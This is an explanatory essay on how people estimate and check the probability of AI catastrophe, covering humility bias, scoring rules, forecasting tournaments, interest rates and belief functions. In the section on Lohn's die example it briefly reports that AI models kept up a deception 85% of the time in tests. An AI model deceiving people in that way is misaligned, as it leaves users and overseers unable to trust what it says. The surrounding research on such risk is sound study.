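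People who know little about a subject may also give high estimates out of modesty. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows hardly anything about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that there won't be one, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 0.007%, which makes Ed's answer about 700 times too high. titotal calls this error "humility bias".

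Ed could have spotted the mistake without asking a geologist. If he gives a 5% chance to each of twenty disasters he knows nothing about, he is predicting that about one of them will happen within 50 years.

A very low figure can also be well founded without a long record to support it. A forum post that titotal discusses called it overconfident to put the chance of someone deliberately steering an asteroid into Earth this century below 1 in 10,000. There are good reasons to go lower. Hardly anyone wants to kill billions of people, the project would need a great deal of money and dozens or hundreds of conspirators, and hitting a planet is much harder than missing one.

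Humility bias leads people away from extreme estimates in either direction, so whether it inflates estimates of AI risk depends on what the evidence supports. Someone with reasons for an estimate of 95% may lower it to 60% for fear of sounding like a fanatic. Geology shows that Ed should have given a lower estimate, but no comparable science shows whether someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% should raise or lower that estimate.

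### Have the critics changed their minds?

Narayanan and Kapoor have extended their argument since 2024 without softening it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they wrote that the probabilities lack meaningful foundations. They added that the effects of AI policies are just as hard to estimate, and that it may be unclear even whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the institute in May 2026, sets out the drawbacks of extraordinary restrictions and argues for making society more resilient.

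When p(doom) became front-page news, they republished the original essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), with a note that the latest estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024. They approve of numerical forecasts in general and don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. Narayanan even advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable, although it also publishes probabilities of an AI catastrophe.

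They also accept numerical estimates for some large disasters. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), they cite a 2019 report that warned a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, and criticise governments for ignoring such warnings. The 1918 influenza killed roughly that many, so this forecast had a precedent. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to their 2025 essay, rejects treating "speculative" risks as a separate category.

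### Can a one-off event have a probability?

Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Not Even Wrong* is more critical, arguing that a claim that can't be wrong about the world gives us no information about it. It begins with John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, the records would have exposed the error. By contrast, the essay argues, someone can replace one story about how AI kills everyone with another, raise an estimate from 5% to 7.5%, and never find an observation that contradicts it.

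The essay addresses the reply that p(doom) only expresses a personal belief. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that subjective probabilities also face the reference class problem, because anyone who judges a unique event still has to decide what kind of event it is. The essay also draws on the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. It argues that p(doom) makes uncertainty look like risk.

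These are good reasons to distrust the numbers, but not to call them meaningless. A single result can't refute a 30% forecast about an election either, since things with a 30% chance often happen. The essay accepts such forecasts because the same person makes hundreds of them, and others can check how often they come true. P(doom) has no set of comparable forecasts, which is again a lack of evidence. The number still has a meaning in Ramsey's sense, because it commits the speaker to accepting some bets and refusing others.

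Alexander's main defence is the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He asks for the probability of heads from a fair coin, from a coin that is probably biased in an unknown direction, and from an unknown process whose results someone has secretly labelled "heads" and "tails". The answer is 50% each time, although the person answering knows much more about the fair coin. A probability therefore shows how likely an outcome is but not how much the speaker knows, so a listener who wants to know that has to ask separately.

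Alexander also describes Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters. If they give a 17% chance that the president will be impeached, and an oil trader who relies on their numbers does better over the years than one who guesses, then Alexander thinks their 17% is more useful than an arbitrary guess of 38%, and that it is natural to call it the probability of impeachment. He says anyone who objects to that word can call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way. His own estimate of the chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 is 20%.

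The trader has a reason to prefer 17% because Samotsvety's earlier numbers worked. Nobody has shown that 20% works better than 2% for extinction, so the argument establishes that a good number could exist but gives no reason to think 20% is that number. Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about politics. His own figure in the earlier reply that compared inventions with species was 33%, with no deadline. Cosmos Institute answers the shmrobability argument by saying that people should either treat the number as a rough guide and stop using it in expected value calculations, or treat it as a serious input to policy and hold it to the standards for one.

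In a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus offered a more practical defence, that numbers let people compare their views and track how they change. Forecasters on the site put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion. Over the same weeks, one news headline said that Moscow probably wouldn't attack and another said flatly that it would not.

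The same reply gives the hypothetical example of a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. Someone then uses AI to help carry out a cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of the risk from AI to one in a thousand. The worrier, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%.

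The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, times a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe after it, gives a risk of ten in a million, but the sceptic began with a total risk of one in a million. To be consistent, the sceptic could move to at most one in 10,000 after the attack. The worrier's numbers are consistent, and imply a 9.2% risk if the attack never happens. The sceptic's mistake supports the case for using numbers, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had said "very unlikely" before the attack and "unlikely" afterwards.

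The reply also objects that people who call a risk "negligible" are making a probability claim. The objection is a little unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who only recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and one of their readers asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk.

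We can know that something raises a risk without knowing how large the risk is. Removing a car's brakes makes a crash more likely, whatever the chance was before. But this requires good evidence about the direction of the effect, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that even the direction is uncertain for AI policies. They also seem to have a rough scale for the risk in mind, because they remark that Lina Khan's 15% estimate is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic. That puts their limit for optimism near 0.015%.

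### From "unknown" to "safe"

In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee what AI will bring, just as nobody at the start of printing foresaw the scientific revolution or the wars of religion. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific future, including extinction, as a distant possibility. He thought that people become gloomier the longer they discuss an open future, because it is easier to picture everything ending than a new world holding together.

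Cowen concluded that "we should take the plunge", although he supported work on alignment and had funded some. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) summarises a conversation two months later in which he said that worriers needed a more convincing case and were too willing to give up freedom to reduce a risk that was far from certain.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accuses Tyler Cowen of the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", the argument that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. The aliens might want to study us, convert us to their religion or buy some uranium. Someone could list a hundred possibilities, only one of which is that the aliens kill everybody, but this wouldn't make the risk 1%.

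Simple arithmetic supports Alexander. If there are 1,000 possible futures, each with a 0.1% chance, the total risk of extinction is 0.2% if two of them end in extinction and 30% if 300 do. Every future is a distant possibility in both cases, so Cowen's agnosticism is compatible with almost any p(doom).

Alexander's own rule for total ignorance has a similar flaw. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance. But "AI kills everyone", "AI rules over everyone" and "AI leaves people in charge" can't all have a 50% chance, because only one of them can be true. The answer again depends on how somebody chose to divide up the possibilities. (He adds that nobody is totally ignorant about AI, since we know, for instance, that most technologies don't destroy the world.)

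Alexander also passes over Cowen's better argument, that refusing AI would not keep us safe. Cowen thinks that the unusually calm period most Americans have lived through is ending anyway, and that AI could help with other dangers. That might justify going ahead even if the risk from AI were considerable, but the argument requires some estimate of the risks with and without AI. Cowen argues that nobody can predict even the medium-term results of such a technology, yet he expects the good to considerably outweigh the bad. That ignorance would undermine his forecast as much as it would a confident forecast of doom.

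People can sometimes foresee a particular failure even when the long-term effects of a technology are unclear. An engineer can tell that a certain reactor design might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change the world. Marcus doubts that humans will go extinct any time soon, but in *p(doom)* he objects more broadly that people who dismiss a risk because nobody can estimate it are confusing what we can know with how likely something is.

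### Do these doubts favour a low estimate?

The lack of a reference class or a theory counts as much against LeCun's 0.01% as against Yampolskiy's 99.999999%. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly criticize high estimates, because people use those to argue for restrictions on AI. They also discuss only the biases that might push estimates up. Even if it is fair to place the burden of proof on high estimates, doing so gives no reason to think the true risk is low.

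titotal makes another point that might seem to favour low figures. A person guessing the population of Tanzania can't go too far wrong, since a country is likely to have more than 10,000 people and fewer than a billion or so. A probability has no such lower limit. An estimate of 10% can be too low by a factor of ten at most, but it can be too high by a factor of a million. For someone deciding what to do, however, the error in percentage points usually matters more. If the right figure is close to zero, 10% is wrong by 10 points, and if the right figure is 90%, it is wrong by 80.

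Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book and finds that the evidence can't support confidence on either side. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, or how society will change before anyone builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky once told a New York Times columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If doom requires bad answers to all three questions, he would need to be about 99.8% sure of each bad answer on average, given bad answers to the earlier questions. A sceptic who puts the chance of doom at 0.01% would need to be about 95% sure of each *good* answer on average, again given bad answers to the earlier questions.

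## Can a forecast of extinction be checked?

A forecaster who can't support a probability with past cases or a theory can still point to a record of accurate forecasts, as weather forecasters do. Nobody can build such a record for extinction, because no one would be left to grade the forecasts if it happened, and we would learn little from survival. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and another gives 10%. They give survival 99% and 90%, so survival would favour the first forecast over the second by a factor of only 99/90, or 1.1.

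*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk forecasting as having slow feedback on accuracy and few good proxies for the long-run outcome. Researchers have therefore looked for indirect checks, starting with how well the same forecasters do on questions that resolve sooner.

### How scoring works

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability once people know the outcome. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance gets (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast gets ln 0.7 = −0.36 if it rains and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it doesn't,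 and scores closer to zero are better.

Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes in a 70% chance of rain can expect a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 for saying so, but 0.25 for exaggerating to 90%. The rules differ most over confident mistakes. If someone says 0% and turns out to be wrong, a long run of good forecasts can offset their Brier score of 1 but not their logarithmic score of minus infinity.

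### How many questions would expose an exaggerator?

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1% and another puts it at one in a million, and the first has the better record on everyday questions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this record is no reason to prefer the 1% estimate. A forecaster can score well on ordinary questions and still overestimate the probability of rare events by a factor of thousands, because such errors barely affect the score.

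To show this, they imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions about different events. The events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and both forecasters know them exactly. F reports the true probabilities, while G reports anything below 1% as 1%, even a one-in-a-million chance. F is therefore the better forecaster, but for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score, each would have to answer roughly a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score.

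The reason is that G's handicap is tiny and luck is large. Write ε for G's floor of 0.01. Only one question in 100 has a true probability below ε, and on those G loses an average of about ε/4. Over all questions, the handicap is ε²/4, or 0.000025 per question. Meanwhile the gap between two forecasters' scores on two unrelated questions has a standard deviation of about 0.7, simply because some events happen and others don't. Averaging shrinks the luck only with the square root of the number of questions, so that number has to be of the order of 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million. (Narayanan and Kapoor leave out the constants. With them, it is about two billion.)

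But tournaments normally ask everyone the same questions, and then most of the luck cancels. F and G give identical answers, and get identical scores, on every event with a true probability above 1%. Only the rare events can separate them. On an event with a true probability *p* below ε, F gains about ε − *p* if nothing happens and loses ln(ε/*p*) if the event occurs. F's average gain is therefore about

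(ε − *p*) − *p* ln(ε/*p*).

Integrating over *p* from 0 to ε gives ε²/2 − ε²/4 = ε²/4, the same handicap as before. Nearly all of the luck comes from the few rare events that do occur. Its variance is the integral of *p* (ln(ε/*p*))² over the same range, which is also ε²/4, so its standard deviation falls from 0.7 to ε/2, or 0.005.

After *N* questions, F's average lead is *N*ε²/4 and the standard deviation of that lead is √*N* × ε/2. For a 95% chance of being ahead, F needs a lead of 1.645 standard deviations, so

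*N* = (1.645 × (ε/2) ÷ (ε²/4))² = (3.29/ε)² ≈ 108,000.

The figure is approximate because about 1,080 of those questions would have true probabilities under 1%, and only about five of those 1,080 events would happen. It is still on the order of 1/ε² rather than 1/ε⁴. The same calculation for the Brier score gives about 81,000 questions instead of a trillion.

An examiner who already suspected G could ask only about rare events and would need about a thousand questions. A few hundred would be enough if each event really had a one-in-a-million chance. If 1% were the right figure for each of 300 unrelated events, the chance that none of them happened would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

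Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call this kind of overestimation undetectable. An ordinary tournament won't detect it, since few include even 1,000 questions, but a tournament about rare events could. We couldn't learn much about AI from it, though, because a forecaster who gives suitably small chances to earthquakes and bank failures has only shown skill at forecasting those events. The reference-class problem returns when someone tries to apply that skill to superintelligence.

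### Do the rules reward high estimates?

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes estimates up. They say the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates so heavily that a forecaster who has only a range in mind should report the higher end of it. Reporting one in a million when the true chance is 1% lowers the average score by 0.082 points, while reporting 1% when the true chance is one in a million lowers it by only 0.010.

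The advice doesn't follow, however. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The forecaster's overall probability of the event is the average of the three, 3.7%. The expected logarithmic score is −0.158 for reporting 3.7%, −0.180 for 1%, −0.187 for 10% and −0.257 for 0.1%. Reporting the high end of the range scores better than reporting the low end, but worse than reporting the average and slightly worse than reporting the middle value.

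In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the best report is the mean, but suggest that the median, here 1%, may be closer to what we intuitively call a person's true belief. Even if it is, a government that can't tell which of the three risks it faces needs the mean, for the same reason as the government that couldn't identify its planet. A wide range of uncertainty puts the mean well above the median, so a scoring rule that rewards reporting the mean does not inflate the estimate.

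Prizes for accuracy would encourage forecasters to understate the risk of extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that the XPT promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates. If such a prize covered extinction, nobody could collect it for predicting extinction correctly, so a forecaster who wants to win should answer 0%.

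### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring lets organisers score a forecast without waiting for the outcome, by comparing it with what other skilled forecasters say, usually the median of a separate group. If forecasters know only that the others are also trying hard to find the right answer, their best prediction of the others' answer is their own best estimate of the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor report that in tests, including one on the effects of Covid-19 policies, the method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

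They doubt that it transfers to AI risk, because it assumes that effort brings people closer to the truth and that nobody has an easier way to guess what the others will say. Suppose ten forecasters have all read the same flawed report and would all say 3%. One of them finds the flaw and realises that the risk is 30%. Unless that person can tell the others, they will earn the most by still saying 3%. The XPT partly dealt with this by letting people argue and rewarding persuasive explanations. But now that its medians are public, participants in any later tournament can use them to guess what others will say, so their forecasts could converge even if nobody has learned anything.

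According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the XPT participants who best predicted other people's views tended to give lower estimates of the risk. If that skill is a sign of good judgement in general, the result supports the lower estimates. But it might only mean that people with typical views find it easy to guess what is typical.

### The questions that have been answered

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 forecasting questions had answers, on subjects from bioweapons to carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst of these groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

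Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still no more accurate than the trend formula. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which such formulas predict well.

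Both groups did badly at forecasting AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they assigned in 2022 to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
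| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The result in each row favours the experts by a factor of between two and four. The four results are closely related, because they all reflect language models improving faster than people expected. Multiplying the factors as if the results were unrelated would give about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, which overstates the evidence.

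The experts' advantage also disappears on questions about climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air was 60 times the true amount, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, and AI happened to be the one that changed fast.

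Forecasters who were more accurate on the 38 questions did not tend to give higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so nobody can currently use this record to choose between 0.38% and 3%. With so few questions, most of them not about AI, a weak relationship could easily have gone unnoticed.

Other forecasts of the speed of AI progress have a similar record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Steinhardt himself and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. Superforecasters on another site, Hypermind, underestimated progress the most, and still did so in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved.

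The misses seem to have become smaller since. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was about right or fairly close on four of five tests and 20 percentage points too low on the fifth, which tested hacking skills. But in spring 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters predicted the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

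### A prize that nobody has awarded

One test of LEAP's forecasts concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by the summer of 2025, when LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to solve another or substantially help solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a median expert forecast of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

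On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations that describe how fluids move. The agents showed that the equations can "blow up", with a tiny part of the fluid moving infinitely fast. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that this took 88 hours and that a computer check confirmed the proof. The agents relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's model. Specialists in computer-checked proofs certified the proof the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

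AI had therefore done twice in 15 months what the median expert gave it a 10% chance of doing once in more than two years. Mathematicians were surprised too. OpenAI had proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in October, and Jonathan Keating of Oxford had never expected to see even that in his lifetime. He called the full result "several orders of magnitude more shocking", according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026).

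The panel's forecasts for 2027 may still score well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) resolves the question as "No" unless the Clay Institute credibly reports that a solution has been found. The institute's rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and then a two-year wait before it considers a prize (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem*, 2026). It might report a solution before awarding any money, which would satisfy the panel's wording. If it reports none by the end of 2027, an expert who said 10% will receive an excellent Brier score of 0.01 despite having underestimated AI.

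Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, anticipated this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that the two-year rule led him to put the chance at 2% for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The medians for 2030 were 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, and Mayland guessed that the same rule might be lowering them. His own estimate rose most because of a remark in January 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype. A different company was the first to solve one, close to the date Hassabis had suggested.

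A question's criteria can also be too easy to meet. Narayanan and Kapoor found a 96% forecast on Metaculus that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. They agreed with the forecast because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams, but they thought this definition was too weak to matter for policy.

### Speed and danger

People who have warned about AI for years can fairly say that it has advanced about as fast as they expected, but that doesn't show they are right about where it leads. If two people give the same probability to AI solving Navier–Stokes, but one expects it to cure cancer afterwards and the other expects it to kill everyone, a solution wouldn't favour either forecast over the other.

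Fast progress should still raise most people's p(doom) for a fixed date. Suppose two people both gave superintelligence a 20% chance by 2050 and now give it 80%. If one of them thinks catastrophe would follow 5% of the time, that person's total rises from 1% to 4%. If the other thinks it would follow half the time, the total rises from 10% to 40%. The pessimist's estimate was ten times the optimist's before the news, and it is ten times the optimist's afterwards. (Faster progress might also leave less time for safety research and so make catastrophe more likely once superintelligence arrives, but how much time that research needs is part of what they disagree about.)

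None of the four AI results in the XPT tested whether people can control a system more capable than they are. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One of them, also about the speed of AI progress, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Bets and interest rates

A prediction market is a poor substitute for grading forecasters of extinction, because its price wouldn't reflect what traders believe. Nobody could collect on a bet after extinction, so the price should settle near zero even if every trader has a p(doom) of 50%.

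Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky avoids this problem by paying the pessimist first, but that makes it a loan. Yudkowsky has to repay twice what he received, adjusted for inflation, which over 13 years is a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year. Whether a pessimist should accept such terms depends partly on what they would do with the money. Someone who would save it should accept only if the savings would more than double, after inflation, by 2030. Their p(doom) doesn't affect the decision, because neither the savings nor the debt matters if the world ends. The break-even probability of 50% applies only to someone who would spend the money immediately and who values a dollar spent now as much as one spent in 2030.

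The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied the same reasoning to the whole economy in 2023. People who expect AI to make them rich have less reason to save, since they will soon have plenty. People who expect it to kill them have less reason to save, since they won't be there to spend it. Either way, lenders should demand higher interest. In a standard model that goes back to Frank Ramsey, who also proposed the betting view of probability, the real interest rate is roughly

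*r* = ρ + δ + θ*g*,

where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth of consumption and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. When Chow and his colleagues wrote, long-term real rates in the United States were below 2%. They concluded that investors did not expect AI to transform the economy or destroy humanity in the next few decades. Anyone who disagreed, they argued, could profit by borrowing cheaply or betting that rates would rise.

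Under this formula, the test detects some beliefs much better than others. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and growth of 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If investors came to expect growth of 30% a year, the rate would rise to 31%, an obvious change. A 10% risk of extinction per decade, close to Hubinger's estimate, adds only about one percentage point, and government borrowing or a change in central bank policy can easily move rates that much. A 50% risk per decade would add about seven points. Low rates in 2023 were therefore good evidence that investors as a group did not expect near-certain doom or explosive growth, but weak evidence about whether they saw a 10% risk.

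Critics also doubt that AI would push everyone towards saving less. People might save more if they expect to lose their jobs or think that only those with capital will share in the gains. Others doubt that bond traders had thought about superintelligence at all. Even if a few had, they could not easily correct the price, because a bet on rising rates pays off only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to enjoy the profit. Chow and his colleagues could answer that a confident pessimist doesn't need to wait for the market, and can take out a long loan and spend it. But few people will risk poverty in old age on a forecast, and banks limit how much they will lend to someone who expects to die before repaying.

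If real interest rates rose sharply because of AI, economists would still have to work out which belief was responsible, because investors who expect to be rich in 2040 and investors who expect to be dead by then would both sell bonds.

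## Are there better ways to state the uncertainty?

A percentage doesn't show how much the speaker knows, as Scott Alexander's coin examples made clear. Some researchers therefore want forecasters to report separately how much they don't know. Others want AI companies to calculate the risk the way engineers do for reactors and aircraft.

### A die with three hidden faces

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses the example of a die to separate randomness from ignorance. (Andrew Lohn is a senior fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University.) Someone has seen three of the die's six faces, one with a star and two blank, and doesn't know what is on the other three. A third of the faces seen have a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable estimate of the probability of rolling one. But only one of the six faces is known to have a star, so the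 evidence supports rolling a star only to a degree of 1/6. The three unseen faces might also have stars, so rolling a star is plausible to a degree of 4/6.

Looking at the die's hidden faces would remove the ignorance but not the randomness of the roll. Lohn thinks most of the uncertainty in forecasts of AI catastrophes comes from ignorance. For example, researchers found that AI models kept up a deception 85% of the time in tests, but nobody knows when a model would start deceiving people in earnest or how society would respond.

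Lohn therefore wants experts to divide their confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, [C, N, I] is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. "Belief" is C, the strength of the evidence for a claim. "Plausibility" is C + I, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against the claim from one. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed the mathematics in the 1960s and 1970s.

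Two experts who both put the risk at 25% could have very different triplets, and a minister would want to know about the difference. One expert might give [0.25, 0.75, 0], which leaves no ignorance and makes both belief and plausibility 25%. The other might give [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], having hardly any evidence either way, which makes belief in a catastrophe 0.1% and its plausibility 99.7%.

### From three numbers back to one

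Lohn gets 25% from both triplets with the formula *p* = C/(C + N), which leaves ignorance out. An equally simple rule, *p* = C + I/2, counts half of the ignorance towards catastrophe and can give a very different answer.

| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | C/(C + N) | C + I/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% | 42% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
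| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| [0.2, 0, 0.8] | 20% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Lohn's formula assumes that whatever the expert doesn't know resembles what they do know. That is reasonable for the die, whose hidden faces may well resemble the visible ones, but the expert with 99.6% ignorance would be extrapolating from very little evidence. Lohn says in a footnote that ignorance works like a starting probability of 50%. Someone who starts at 50% and learns almost nothing should stay near 50%, as they do when the ignorance is split equally. The last row is a bigger problem for the formula, which gives a 100% probability of catastrophe when an expert has a little evidence for it, none against it and a great deal of ignorance.

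One of Lohn's claims depends on the formula for converting triplets to percentages. Before the Forecasting Research Institute's discussion between sceptical and concerned forecasters, the two groups' medians were 0.1% and 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same belief in catastrophe, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned group. If ignorance is split equally, however, these triplets give about 25% and 50%, so the groups differ by a factor of two instead of 250. Lohn is right that an analyst can't work out a triplet from a single percentage and has to ask the expert for more information.

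### Combining two experts

Suppose expert A is 15% certain of a catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain. Lohn combines their views in several ways, and the result depends heavily on how each method treats the remaining 85% and 80%.

If the remainders are evidence *against* catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying them gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for agreement that a catastrophe will happen, and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for agreement that it won't. The other 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so belief becomes 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Ronald Yager's rule moves the conflict into ignorance instead, giving [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

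If the remainders are ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8], and they no longer conflict. The experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.03, A alone supports it with 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12, and B alone supports it with 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17. Under either rule, belief in catastrophe is the total of these, 32%, and plausibility is 100%.

| What the remainder means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
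|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against, but the analyst trusts each expert only 30% | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, but the analyst trusts each expert only 30% | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2% because it treats each as the result of independent evidence that lowered the expert's estimate from 50%. If both experts had started at 10%, their evidence would have raised their estimates, and combining it by Bayes' theorem would give about 28%.

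AI experts are rarely independent, because many have read the same papers. For experts who interpret shared evidence differently, Lohn suggests a form of the logarithmic averaging used for ordinary probabilities. If the analyst trusts each expert only 30%, their separate beliefs are 4.5% and 6%, and this method combines them into 5.2%.

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, pointed out that Dempster's rule can also produce absurd results. Suppose one expert is 99% certain that AI will leave humans in charge and another is 99% certain that it will kill everyone. Each gives the remaining 1% to humans surviving but no longer being in charge. That is the only outcome both experts consider possible, so the rule treats it as 100% certain.

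Lohn concedes that having several rules with strange and varied results is an important shortcoming. He also accepts that belief and plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that they may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. He aims to communicate risk better rather than to measure it more accurately.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl made a deeper criticism in 1990, arguing that belief functions represent "if–then" knowledge badly and that updating them can leave people with beliefs that can't support rational decisions. Lohn quotes Pearl's praise for their "rich language for describing the evidence gathered", but Pearl added that the available methods for combining evidence couldn't use this richness. The problem is that belief measures how far the evidence *proves* a claim, not how likely the claim is to be true.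 In one of Lohn's examples, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Belief in his guilt is 80%, but the probability is higher, because he might be guilty even if the witness is unreliable.

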